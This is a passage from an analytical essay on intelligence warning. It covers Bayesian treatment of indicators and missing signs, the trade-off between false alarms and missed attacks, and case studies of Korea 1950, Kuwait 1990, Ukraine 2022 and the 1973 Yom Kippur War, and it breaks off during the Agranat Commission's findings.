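Bayes' rule applies to missing signs too. If a sign has an 80 per cent chance of appearing before an attack and a 20 per cent chance otherwise, it has a 20 per cent chance of being absent before an attack and an 80 per cent chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio for its absence is therefore one quarter. Analysts who had reached 39 per cent after three independent signs, and then established that a fourth had not occurred, would have to lower their estimate to about 14 per cent.

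That calculation assumes that they would have noticed the fourth sign. Suppose instead that collection picks it up only one time in ten when it occurs, and never reports it by mistake. A report of the sign still has a ratio of 4, because poor coverage reduces both probabilities by the same factor. But the lack of a report has a ratio of 0.92 to 0.98, or about 0.94, and would lower the probability of attack only from 39 per cent to about 38.

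If an attacker must take a certain step and collectors are sure to see it, the step's absence has a likelihood ratio of zero and rules the attack out. The strict definition of an indicator that Patton used relies on this logic, as does Culver's argument that China was not about to invade Taiwan. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that the attacker could skip or hide the step, the ratio is no longer zero, and someone who was already worried should stay a little worried.

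Silence can also be a sign. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a Bayesian model of the weeks before Pearl Harbor and concluded that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which people misinterpreted at the time. A silent fleet might be in harbour or hiding, and the likelihood ratio depends on how often fleets go quiet for each reason. However, Blum and Paté-Cornell already knew where the fleet had been, which makes it much easier to choose what to put into such a model.

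Grabo worried that analysts using Bayesian methods would enter each new report as it arrived and neglect what had not happened. This is a fault of the routine, since the mathematics lets analysts count an absence as evidence. But someone has to check regularly which expected reports have not arrived, and a list of indicators may suit this better than a chronology, which records only events that occurred.

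### False alarms and the threshold

Analysts must eventually decide whether a probability is high enough to warrant a warning. Even a rule with an error rate that sounds low can produce frequent mistaken warnings of war. If an office checks its list once a month, and its rule raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the months when no attack is coming, then over twenty years without an attack it will make 240 checks and raise about twelve false alarms, or one roughly every twenty months.

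The next table also uses invented figures and assumes that one attack occurs in those twenty years. It compares three rules that use the same evidence but require different amounts of it.

| Rule | False alarms per monthly check | Chance of catching the attack | False alarms in 20 years | Chance that a given alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand strong evidence | 0.5% | 40% | about 1 | about 25% |
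| Accept moderate evidence | 5% | 80% | about 12 | about 6% |
| Accept weak evidence | 20% | 95% | about 48 | about 2% |

Even under the strictest rule, three alarms in four would be false, and the rule would miss most attacks. Even competent analysts would raise this many false alarms, because attacks are so rare that a small error rate over all the quiet months produces more false alarms than true ones.

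Accuracy would also be a poor way to choose between the rules, because an office that never warned of anything would be right in 239 months out of 240. In a footnote to *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), his influential article on intelligence failure, the American political scientist Richard Betts repeats a story about a man who served in the British Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950. Worriers had come to him every year to predict war, he reputedly said, and he had denied it each time: "I was only wrong twice." Chan's *The Intelligence of Stupidity* argues more generally that nobody can assess warning forecasts by their accuracy alone, without regard to the policy they serve.

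A better rule compares the cost of a precaution with the damage it would prevent. If a precaution costs 2 units and would prevent 100 units of damage in an attack, it is worth taking once the chance of attack exceeds 2 per cent. If mobilising the army costs 20 units and would also prevent 100, the chance must exceed 20 per cent. On these invented figures, a government facing the 4 per cent risk from the earlier example should take the first precaution but not mobilise. At 39 per cent, mobilising would be worth the cost.

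So there need not be a single threshold for every response. Grabo thought officials were most receptive to early and tenuous warning when they could respond with something modest, such as a diplomatic approach, and least receptive when they would have to move forces or call up reservists. By the arithmetic, they are roughly right to behave this way, though it may look like reluctance to face facts. The exception is a precaution that the adversary might mistake for preparation to attack, because it carries a risk of starting the war that is hard to quantify.

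### Betts's argument and the replies to it

In the 1978 article, Betts argued that a more sensitive warning system reduces the risk of surprise but raises more false alarms, which make people less responsive to warnings. If so, the benefit of lowering the threshold is smaller than in the table, because the extra alarms make people less likely to act on the real one. He counted worst-case analysis, in which analysts assume the most dangerous explanation of ambiguous evidence, among the remedies that solve old problems while creating new ones.

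False alarms can lead people to dismiss real warnings. In July 2012, three intruders set off an alarm when they broke into the Y-12 nuclear facility in Tennessee, but security officers ignored it because the site had hundreds of false alarms every month. Israel's chief of staff similarly lost credibility before the 1973 war because his warning that May had proved wrong.

The trade-off is part of a more pessimistic argument by Betts. He held that major failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, so he thought organisational reform could not prevent such failures. He kept this view in his later book *Enemies of Intelligence*, writing that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures" (quoted in FAS 2007, a publication of the Federation of American Scientists). He also argued in the book that nobody can optimise one part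 of an intelligence system without damaging others, so reformers should make small changes.

One reply, which Betts himself quotes from the scholar Avi Shlaim, is that the count of false alarms is too high because it includes warnings that deterred the attack. The point is sound but hard to use in an argument about any particular alarm, because an analyst who was wrong can say the same thing.

Another reply disputes how much false alarms harm later responses. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on public warnings, describes a long-standing belief, of particular concern to weather agencies, that people who grow sceptical of warnings become desensitised to the risk. It recommends including information about uncertainty in every warning, telling the public the reasons for false alarms, and having someone people trust deliver the message. An audience that hears "one chance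 in four" has less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens. But a weather agency warns a large public about a familiar hazard and can explain its mistakes openly. A warning officer briefs a few busy people who may remember each unnecessary alert, and may be unable to explain a false alarm fully because the explanation depends on secret sources or on an adversary's unknown reasons.

Blum and Paté-Cornell accept the trade-off and manage it by weighing false positives and false negatives by their probabilities and consequences. Their model gave low probabilities to the various possible attacks in 1941, but the consequences were so serious that even those estimates might have helped decision-makers. Engineers take a similar approach to monitoring machinery. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* sets out a way to choose the best warning threshold from the rates of false positives and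 false negatives, provided that the organisation can pass signals on and react to them. Engineers can often estimate those rates by testing a sensor many times, but intelligence agencies have seen too few wars to estimate them this way and would have to guess.

Demanding stronger evidence also has drawbacks, which can be harder to see. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, used Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war to argue that planners who divide warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" gain a false sense of security. A government that plans to respond only to unambiguous warning has in effect chosen the rule in the top row of the table, even if it has not considered how often that rule would miss an attack.

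The best answer to Betts, in my judgement of the arguments, is that the trade-off is fixed only for a given body of evidence.

If analysts learn that the army in the worked example always opens field hospitals before a war but almost never for an exercise, they can both catch more attacks and raise fewer false alarms. Grabo similarly reported that experienced warning analysts who knew their facts had sometimes calmed colleagues who were excited by a few alarming rumours. Better evidence can ease the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms but cannot remove it, because some signs will always be ambiguous.

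### Tests of the methods

In the late 1960s the CIA began to study whether analysts would produce better warnings if they estimated the component probabilities and used Bayes' rule to combine them. Academic experiments on simulated problems had suggested that people change their minds too little when strong evidence arrives, and that the calculation corrects for this.

The agency also applied the method retrospectively to China's intervention in the Korean War. According to Grabo, this gave odds of 3 to 1 in favour of major intervention as of mid-November 1950. She thought the analysts who had studied the indications most thoroughly would have given odds of perhaps 5 to 1 without any formula. Neither figure is strong evidence, because nobody wrote down numerical odds in 1950. She also warned that a retrospective study can easily omit the false and irrelevant reports the original analysts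 had to deal with.

A live test came in 1969, after the Soviet Union and China fought on their border. In August several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack within a month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes how six senior analysts from six CIA offices then estimated the probability of an attack every week through September, using two methods side by side.

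For the conventional method, each analyst simply stated a probability. The Bayesian method took several steps:

1. Each analyst gave a starting probability on 30 August.
2. A week later, each listed the events of that week that had influenced his opinion. An event could be something that had not happened, such as a call-up of Soviet reservists.
3. The organisers merged the lists into one, combining entries that described the same event so that the items would be roughly independent.
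4. Each analyst estimated how likely it was that each event had really occurred, and how likely it would be if an attack were coming and if it were not.
5. A version of Bayes' rule turned these answers into a new probability, which became the starting point for the following week.

The six analysts' starting estimates were 20, 20, 25, 35, 40 and 85 per cent. No attack came, so lower figures were closer to what happened. For five of the analysts, the Bayesian figure was always lower than the one they gave directly. For Analyst B, who started at 85 per cent, it was always higher.

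This is weak evidence that the Bayesian method forecasts better. There was only one outcome, and any procedure that lowered everyone's estimates would have looked good, including one that halved them regardless of what was in the reports. The same people also used both methods, so one set of answers may have affected the other. Fisk also describes the hypothesis differently in different places, as an attack on China's nuclear facilities, a general offensive and a nuclear attack. He wrote that one could not say categorically that the method excelled at forecasting.

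The experiment does show how much the starting point matters. If the analysts who began at 20 and 85 per cent had both received evidence with a likelihood ratio of one quarter, they would have moved to about 6 and 59 per cent. Their estimates of the probability of war would still have been far apart, even though they agreed on the strength of the evidence.

Fisk thought the main benefit was a record of how each analyst judged the evidence. Before the experiment, analysts accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. Afterwards they could see from the record that, for example, Analyst B considered the Soviet premier Kosygin's September visit to Peking irrelevant, while Analyst E considered it a strong sign that war would not come. Two participants also valued the meetings because they brought out information and arguments that the offices would not otherwise have shared.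 Grabo similarly said that the discussion involved in drafting an indicator list was worth more than the list itself.

She doubted that the formula would constrain an unwilling analyst, who would simply lower his ratios if the odds came out higher than he liked. Analysts might also disagree about which reports to include, since specialists on foreign armies often refused to count a troop movement until they had confirmed it. And an adversary could distort the result by planting reports that looked reliable but all supported the wrong conclusion.

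Statistical models avoid some of these problems by using many cases. The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the American government, studied the start of civil wars and collapses of democracy around the world. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone et al., 2010) describes a model that separated countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable, two years ahead. It was over 80 per cent accurate for the period from 1955 to 2003. The model needed only a few variables, and the strongest predictor was the type of political regime.

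Because the researchers included countries where nothing happened, they could estimate both halves of the likelihood ratio. But the threshold problem remains. If 3 of 160 countries were about to become unstable, and a model classified 80 per cent of those countries and 80 per cent of the rest correctly, it would flag two or three of the right countries and wrongly flag about thirty-one others. The variables also describe conditions that make instability likely, rather than steps someone takes towards it, so they are better for choosing which countries to watch than for judging whether an attack is coming.

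*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that intelligence organisations teach. An analyst using it sets out several explanations and compares each piece of evidence with all of them. Two groups of analysts from the same cohort, only one of which had just trained in the method, worked on a probability problem. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group was slightly more accurate overall.

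Arithmetic done after the analysts had finished did help. The researchers adjusted each person's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, for instance by making them add up to 100 per cent across all the possibilities, and then combined the answers of several people. Together these steps cut the average error by 61 per cent. The test problem was artificial and had a calculable answer, unlike a border crisis. Still, an office could apply both steps with little effort to the estimates its analysts already make.

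None of these studies tested an indicator list, and there appears to be no published controlled experiment on one. Such an experiment would give two groups of analysts the same reports but give only one group a list, and it would include periods that ended in an attack and periods that did not. Reports from the periods without an attack would be harder to assemble. Grabo wanted offices to keep good files on past crises, but thought that they could then usually destroy virtually all the other current information on the problem.

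## Warnings that were right and how governments answered them

Nobody seems to have tested indicator lists in a controlled experiment, so their defenders point to crises in which analysts read the signs correctly. Few such cases are public. Grabo notes that a successful warning may go unnoticed even inside the government, because officials can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, adds that neither the CIA's analytic directorate nor its critics keep a scorecard of successes. The best-known correct warnings are therefore the ones that leaders doubted, and these cases probably make leaders look more stubborn than they usually are.

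### Korea, 1950

Grabo recalls a colleague saying that indications analysts had forecast both the North Korean attack in June 1950 and the Chinese intervention later that year. A newcomer to intelligence replied that the analysts couldn't have done a very good job, "because no one believed you".

The story comes from an advocate of the method, who names no analyst and cites no document. Davis counts the communist attacks on South Korea among the major "failures to warn effectively", but this doesn't refute her, because he defines strategic warning as including effective communication to policy officials. His list also includes Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which at least one official did forecast. An attack's place on the list means that it surprised a government, but some of that government's analysts may have expected it.

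The forecast of the North Korean attack is less plausible as a success for the method than the other forecast. In June 1950 the Watch Committee did not yet exist, and the agencies' check list covered Soviet preparations for war. Some analysts may well have expected the attack, but they had no agreed list for Korea.

China's intervention in the Korean War is a better example. In early October 1950 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would act if American troops crossed into North Korea. On 12 October the CIA nevertheless advised that full-scale intervention was not probable that year. Three days later General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, told President Truman that there was very little chance of it.

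The CIA's later Bayesian reconstruction favoured major intervention, but only as of mid-November. Chinese troops had already fought American and South Korean units by then, so the remaining question was how many more would come. A fair test of Grabo's claim would need the reports the analysts wrote in 1950, including any forecasts of attacks that never came.

### From a judgement to a warning level

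A forecast has more effect if it automatically changes what an organisation does. By 1990 the American armed forces had a scale for this purpose, the watch condition (WATCHCON). *A Chronology of Defense Intelligence in the Gulf War* (Shellum, 1997) records how they used it before the invasion of Kuwait.

The scale measures how concerned intelligence staff are about a "warning problem", meaning a set of detectable events that might lead to a threat or crisis in a particular country or region. A warning problem is, in effect, an indicator list that a named office has agreed to watch. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence service, gives these definitions and dates for Iraq:

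| Level | Meaning | Who set it, in 1990 | What accompanied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Potential threat | Central Command, 24 April | Higher priority for collection on Iraq |
| III | Increased threat | Central Command and DIA, 21 July | A special working group, opened the next day |
| II | Significant threat | Central Command, 24 July; DIA, 25 July | Warning reports to policy officials and other agencies |
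| I | Clear and immediate threat | Central Command and DIA, 1 August | A larger task force, and reports that invasion was imminent |

Central Command, which ran American military operations in the Gulf, could raise the level without waiting for the DIA, as it did in April and again on 24 July. It could also issue a "status change" between changes of level when events made the threat more or less likely. It issued its first on 11 June, five weeks before Iraq publicly threatened Kuwait. The chronology contains no record of a civilian leader approving any of these steps.

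This independence was possible because WATCHCON mainly directs intelligence work. A higher level brings more satellite coverage, analysts and reports, but it does not move military forces. A separate scale, DEFCON, sets the readiness of American forces. On 1 August, for the first time, a command and the DIA reached WATCHCON I before a conflict had begun, but the United States still had only token forces in the Gulf.

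### Kuwait, 1990

On 17 July 1990 Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, publicly threatened Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, accusing them of driving down the price of oil. Iraq was about $80 billion in debt after its war with Iran. Over the next two weeks the DIA recorded these signs:

- 19 July: two Iraqi divisions moving towards the Kuwaiti border.
- 21 July: parts of two more armoured divisions, but no supply units with them.
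- 22 July: more than 3,000 military vehicles heading south, and rocket launchers being loaded onto railway wagons.
- 23 July: more artillery, the first anti-aircraft missile unit, and work on a supply site near the border.
- 27 July: the supply train of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, moving south.
- 1 August: artillery in the forward positions that an offensive would require.

The later signs were better evidence than the earlier ones that an attack was coming, because a leader who only wants to frighten a neighbour needs visible tanks but has less need for combat supplies.

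The DIA raised its warning level without making its written judgements correspondingly more alarming. On 25 July, the day it went to level II, it calculated that Iraq could occupy all of Kuwait in five days but thought Iraq unlikely to use force. On 27 July it reported in its daily digest that tensions were subsiding. The same day, its senior officer for the Middle East told Kuwait's ambassador in Washington unequivocally that Iraq was going to invade. Kuwait had partially stood down its forces on 26 July because it was growing confident about talks among the oil-exporting countries.

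So an official who followed the level and one who read the digest could have drawn opposite conclusions. The level mainly reflected what Iraq had become able to do, while the digest reflected what most analysts thought it would do. A single scale hides this difference unless the accompanying text explains it.

*The Generals' War* (Gordon and Trainor, 1995), an account of the Gulf War based on interviews and official documents, describes the post of Charles Allen, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, as a "bureaucratic Siberia" with a tiny staff. On 25 July Allen issued a "warning of war" that put the chance of an Iraqi attack on Kuwait at 60 per cent. The next day he took a specialist in satellite images to see Richard Haass, who handled the Middle East on the White House's National Security Council staff, but left feeling that he had not persuaded Haass.

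On the morning of 1 August, satellite photographs showed that Iraq had moved tanks and artillery close to the border overnight and flown ground-attack aircraft to southern airfields. Allen issued a "warning of attack", raised his estimate of the chance of an attack to at least 70 per cent and wrote that Saddam might aim to depose Kuwait's ruling family. He then drove to the White House and told Haass that Iraq would attack by the end of the day. He also had an aide to Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pulled out of a briefing. Haass passed the message on and senior officials met late that afternoon, but the White House still did not treat it as a crisis. Iraq invaded in the early hours of 2 August.

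Allen's written estimate rose only from 60 to 70 per cent, and both figures count as "probable" on Grabo's scale. The change from "war" to "attack" was more significant, and what he said in person went further than either document. A reader who compared only the numbers would have seen little reason to respond differently on 1 August.

These details depend heavily on Gordon and Trainor. *When Will We Listen?* (Mitzel, 1997), a US Air War College paper, also says that Allen expected the invasion a week ahead, but it takes the date from their book. In a discussion published by Brookings (2015), a former CIA officer recalled that within 48 hours of Saddam's speech the agency had detected more than five divisions moving and had begun to warn explicitly that Iraq was not bluffing. This is hard to reconcile with the DIA's chronology, which has only two divisions moving by then, and with Gordon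 and Trainor's report that most of Allen's intelligence colleagues thought Iraq was bluffing. I would trust the DIA's dated chronology over a memory from 25 years later.

### Why so few people moved

The main obstacle was a rival explanation that fitted most of the same evidence. Haass (2015) recalled that he and most of his colleagues believed Saddam was bluffing to make Kuwait cut its oil output. They would have expected a bluff to involve a large, visible force on the border.

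Allen replied that Iraq could have bluffed for less money. A British military attaché who travelled from Kuwait City to Baghdad on 23 July counted 3,000 vehicles carrying war supplies towards the border, some of them from civilian ministries. Allen reasoned that a government short of cash would not disrupt its own economy as a bluff. He also told Mitzel that the force was much larger than Iraq needed to seize Kuwait's part of a disputed oil field.

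Officials had also started out thinking war was unlikely. In 1989 the agencies had issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, which concluded that Iraq was tired of war and needed time to rebuild. They considered it so uncontroversial that they approved it by telephone. Davis writes that Doug MacEachin, who later headed analysis at the CIA, found that analysts had rarely questioned the assumption that Iraq would have to recover before fighting again. Gordon and Trainor argue that poverty made Iraq more likely to go to war, because it had a huge army, few jobs for discharged soldiers and a rich neighbour.

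King Hussein of Jordan and President Mubarak of Egypt also reassured Washington, saying as late as 31 July that Saddam was only blustering. Many officials believed that Arab states did not attack one another, although Britain had sent troops to protect Kuwait from Iraq in 1961. James Baker, then the American secretary of state, later wrote that "no realistic calculation of his interests" could have foreseen a full-scale invasion, but the decision depended on how Saddam himself saw those interests.

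Accepting Allen's warning meant admitting that the administration's policy of moderating Iraq through trade and diplomacy had failed. Allen had also hurt his credibility by telling the White House in February and March 1990 that a Soviet crackdown on Lithuania was imminent, when none followed. Betts described this effect of false alarms.

Mitzel argues that analysts should have known even sooner, because Saddam's speeches and Iraq's letter to the Arab League, which accused Kuwait of aggression, made an invasion nearly certain by 17 July. Those signs were worth taking seriously, but Mitzel selected them knowing what happened next. Saddam had also threatened to burn half of Israel if it attacked Iraq, and his complaints about oil targeted the Emirates as well as Kuwait, yet he invaded only Kuwait. Allen said that the speeches had not been a defining part of his analysis.

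Washington had options short of war. Central Command's planners proposed speeding up an aircraft carrier on its way to the region, moving supply ships towards Saudi Arabia, and sending fighters or bombers, but they got no reply from the Joint Chiefs. Powell later denied being reluctant but conceded that he "did not leap on it". The administration took one small step, sending refuelling aircraft to the Emirates for an exercise.

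If the administration had accepted a 60 per cent chance of invasion, most of these precautions would have been easy to justify. Time was also short. A 1979 Pentagon study had estimated that substantial American ground forces would need ten to twenty days to reach the Gulf. Allen's first warning came eight days before the invasion, too late to send such a force but early enough to redirect a carrier. His second left time for little more than a stern message to Baghdad. Nobody can know whether a show of force would have deterred Saddam, but if it had, people might have thought Allen had raised his second false alarm of the year.

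### Ukraine, 2021 to 2022

The signs before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 were much more public. Commercial satellites photographed the camps, and people posted videos of military trains online. The main signs included:

- a build-up near Ukraine in spring 2021, after which Russia left much of the equipment in place
- a second build-up from the autumn, which American officials put at more than 150,000 troops by mid-February
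- demands in December that NATO rule out further expansion and pull back forces from eastern Europe
- troops sent to Belarus for an exercise, within reach of Kyiv, who stayed when it was due to end
- blood supplies and field hospitals near the border
- extra landing ships sent to the Black Sea.

Governments agreed that the troops were there but disagreed about what they were for. The same evidence can leave two governments far apart if they started with different estimates. Suppose both think the build-up is four times as likely before an invasion as during a bluff. A government that first put the chance of invasion at 30 per cent should raise it to 63 per cent, and one that started at 5 per cent should raise it to 17 per cent.

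Now suppose an ally reports that it has seen the invasion plan. The first government trusts the report and gives it a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises its estimate to 94 per cent. The second suspects the report is politically biased and gives it a ratio of 1.5, which raises its estimate to 24 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from their own assumptions.

The United States had intelligence about Russia's plans as well as its troops, and Britain, its closest intelligence partner, shared its view. Ikani (2025) writes in *Beyond the Binary* that American agencies warned of a possible invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and said that President Putin would decide at the last minute. She quotes a newspaper reconstruction that judged the warnings had described later events "in extraordinary detail".

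The French and German governments distrusted American intelligence about a Russian invasion of Ukraine. The United States had been wrong about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war and had just been surprised by the fall of Kabul in August 2021. A French insider said people considered American intelligence prone to political manipulation. Germany's foreign intelligence chief was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had a difficult journey home by road.

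France also had strategic reasons to doubt that Russia would invade. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, said in March 2022 that French intelligence services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a monstrous cost and thought Russia had other options. They forecast the cost well but wrongly assumed that Putin expected it too, much as Baker had assumed that Saddam saw Iraq's interests as Americans did. Davis calls this mistake mirror-imaging.

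Ukraine's leaders were divided over the threat. The head of military intelligence, Kyrylo Budanov, had publicly predicted in November 2021 that Russia would be ready to attack early in the new year. But in late January President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. Russian troops had been on Ukraine's borders since 2014, so another build-up was less striking there than in Washington. Zelensky also had more to lose from a false alarm, because mobilising would have been costly and might have given Russia a pretext to invade. His public statements may therefore not reflect how likely he thought an invasion was.

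### What leaders expect a warning to contain

The American scholar James Wirtz argues that indications and warning has fallen out of fashion because leaders and the public now want "specific event predictions" instead of signs that danger is growing. Such a prediction would identify who will do what, where, when, how and why, early enough to prevent it.

Wirtz regards such predictions as the ideal but thinks they are extraordinarily difficult, for theoretical, bureaucratic and cognitive reasons. He acknowledges that analysts sometimes succeed. American naval intelligence predicted the Japanese attack on Midway in 1942, and American intelligence agencies detected the Soviet missiles in Cuba before they were all in place. Both successes came from unusually direct evidence, with decoded messages revealing the Midway attack and aerial photographs revealing the missiles.

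Indicators rarely show exactly what an adversary will do or when. The steps on a list may fit several courses of action, and an army that is ready to attack can wait, as the forces around Czechoslovakia did in 1968. A precise date makes a warning easier to act on but also easier to discredit. Before the invasion of Ukraine, American officials reportedly told allies that the attack could come on 16 February 2022. When that day passed without an invasion, some sceptics treated it as proof that the whole warning was wrong, but the invasion began eight days later.

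I think Wirtz is right that leaders ask for more than the method can provide, although their wish is reasonable. A defence minister cannot tell from a general report of rising danger which border to reinforce, and an agency that issues such reports often enough will seldom be found to have given no warning. A working group on intelligence reform, whose 1996 study Davis reviews, suggested judging warning instead by whether the country was at an appropriate level of readiness. The group preferred a government that was surprised by a particular attack but prepared for the general threat to one that expected the attack and was unready. By this test the response to Iraq in 1990 was a failure, even though Allen's forecast was right.

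This test makes prediction less important, but no country can afford to stay ready for every threat. Leaders still have to decide which threats to spend money on, and a forecast helps them do that. In earlier work on the 1968 Tet Offensive in Vietnam, Wirtz also argued that warnings lose value after a certain point, because a government needs time to mobilise its defences and can use up that time waiting for a specific prediction.

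### Degrees of success

Ikani objects to calling warnings simply successes or failures. She argues that people tend to judge the process by the outcome, though analysts may reach a correct conclusion through poor reasoning or a wrong one through sound reasoning. If analysts warned of a threat but leaders ignored them, calling the whole episode an intelligence failure may lead to reforms of the part that worked.

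She assesses the analytical, process and political parts of warning separately. These cover whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, whether the warning reached the right people in a usable form, and whether leaders were receptive. Leaders don't have to act on every warning to count as receptive, but they do have to take it seriously and dismiss it only on its merits. She gives each part one of five grades, from full success to complete failure, and tries the scheme on three cases.

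| Case | Analysis | Process | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 American election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| The European Union before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

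The American case shows why separate grades are useful, since better analysis would have made little difference. Agencies knew by 2015 that Russian hackers had entered the Democratic Party's computers. But when an FBI agent telephoned the party's national committee that September, the operator transferred him to a general help desk, and the committee did not cooperate fully until the following June.

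Before Russia annexed Crimea, by contrast, the warnings reached the right meetings. The European Union's consulate in Crimea reported troop movements in January and February 2014, and the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers repeatedly warned their colleagues about Russia. As in 2022, officials judged the warnings partly by who gave them, and they discounted the two ministers as anti-Russian hawks. Several governments also had energy and trade interests to protect.

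Ikani counts the American warnings about Ukraine as a success because the Biden administration accepted them, even though Russia still invaded. But persistent warnings from Washington did not convince the French and German governments, so any judgment of whether a warning succeeded has to specify the recipient.

The grades also depend on how the assessor judges motives. Haass listened to Allen in July 1990 but rejected his conclusion because he had another explanation for the troops. An assessor could count this as dismissing a warning on its merits or as protecting a policy. The grade descriptions are also open to interpretation, since a "near success" allows minor delays and a "moderate" one allows noticeable delays.

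Ikani has tried the scheme only on three events that happened. Apparent false alarms would be harder to grade, because some may have been warnings that helped prevent the event. Allen's warning about Lithuania shows another difficulty. No crackdown came in the spring of 1990, but Soviet troops killed civilians in Vilnius, the capital, the following January. The warning could have been mistaken, or right about the danger but ten months early.

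## Exercises, repeated alerts and deception before the 1973 war

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt attacked Israeli positions along the Suez Canal and Syria attacked on the Golan Heights. Israel had held both areas since the 1967 war. The attacks surprised Israel's army and government, although its analysts had seen most of the preparations. Avi Shlaim, in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976), described the analysts' information on enemy moves as ample and accurate, and asked why they still misread the enemy's intentions.

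### What Israel thought Egypt needed

Israeli military intelligence worked from an assumption later called "the conception". The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry chaired by Israel's chief justice, set out its two parts. The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its airfields. The second was that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Together they implied that neither country would attack while Egypt lacked that air power.

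Copple describes the conception as an informal checklist that also required Egypt to have enough Scud missiles to deter Israeli strikes deep inside the country. In effect, the aircraft were an indicator in Patton's strict sense, a step the adversary must take before it is ready to fight.

The assumption had a sound basis at first. According to *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War* (Ben-Zvi, 1995), Israel had good evidence from 1971 and 1972 that Egypt's generals feared disaster if they attacked without adequate air defences. In July 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, expelled some 20,000 Soviet advisers, which looked like a further sign of weakness.

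Egypt then changed its plan. Soviet arms deliveries resumed in early 1973, and the generals prepared to cross the canal but advance no further than their anti-aircraft missiles could protect them. Unlike the old plan, this one did not require long-range bombers. Israeli intelligence reported the new weapons fully, but its analysts had not asked which plan Egypt was using and still believed the country could not successfully attack across the canal before 1975.

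Some writers think the commission was too hard on the analysts. An essay in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, argues that flexible working assumptions are natural and that the conception was not a dogma. This is a good defence of the conception as it stood in 1972, but a weaker one by the autumn of 1973. Brigadier-General Arye Shalev, who ran the research department, testified that he had been willing to re-examine the conception from time to time, but the commission found that his assessments had never departed from it.

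### The spring alert

In April 1973 Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, told his northern commanders that Egypt, Libya and Syria had "embarked on a collision course with Israel". Egypt massed troops near the canal in May, and Israel mobilised in response. Mobilising was expensive because the army relied on reservists with civilian jobs. A note in *Analysis, War, and Decision* records that the Israeli command thought an attack more likely that May than it did in October.

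When no attack came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost his credibility, and the intelligence analysts became more confident. In testimony quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units*, an officer named Bendman said the analysts had judged the May build-up to be an exercise, though some senior commanders disagreed. Being right made them readier to reach the same judgement in the autumn, and most still held it on 5 October, the day before the war.

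Dayan's April statement gave no date, which is how Grabo thought analysts should normally warn, and it proved correct. A warning that Egypt would attack in May would have been wrong by June.

### The last two weeks

Copple writes that Egypt had held yearly exercises called Tahrir near the canal since the late 1960s so that Israel would come to see a surge of troops as normal. The 1973 exercise, Tahrir 41, was due to end on 7 October. The dates in the table come from Ben-Zvi, except those for the reservists, which come from Copple.

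| Date | What Israel observed | Possible harmless explanation | What fitted badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–26 September | Syria massing tanks and anti-aircraft missiles opposite the Golan Heights | Defensive deployment | 31 missile batteries covered the heights, against one in January |
| 29 September | Large Egyptian manoeuvres | Yearly exercise | Whole divisions were practising, with the largest ammunition stocks yet reported |
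| 1 October | Egyptian troops clearing minefields, building roads and bringing up bridges | Practice for a crossing | The work was more than the exercise needed |
| 4 October | Notice that Egypt had released 20,000 reservists | The exercise was ending | The forces at the canal were still growing |
| 4 October | Soviet aircraft arriving in Cairo and Damascus to evacuate advisers' families | A quarrel with Moscow, as in 1972 | An exercise gives families no reason to leave |

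Israeli intelligence described the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise. During a secret visit on 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan had warned of an attack on both fronts.

Dayan took the Syrian threat seriously much earlier than the Egyptian one. He could think of no defensive reason for Syria to put its missiles at the front instead of around Damascus, and he worried about the Israeli settlements on the Golan Heights. By 5 October the Israeli army had increased its tanks there from about 70 to 188, though Syria had moved 850 into position for an attack. Dayan accepted that the Egyptian activity on the canal was an exercise until the evening of 4 October, when he learned that the Soviet families were leaving.

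According to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*, the commission's chairman wrote to Major-General Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, that Zeira had failed to disclose fully what he knew about the evacuation. On 5 October Zeira's branch began to doubt its assessment but still called war a "low probability", and even "lower than low". At about 4.30 the next morning Zeira reported that war would begin at 18.00, but it began at about 14.00.

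### What the commission found

The Agranat Commission first blamed Zeira and Shalev for holding stubbornly to the conception and for explaining away a build-up that was unprecedented in its size and in how it faced the front. It also criticised Zeira for assuring the army, without grounds, that he could always give enough warning for an orderly call-up of reserves. The army based its defence plans on this assurance and never properly worked out how its regular forces alone would hold off a surprise attack on both fronts.

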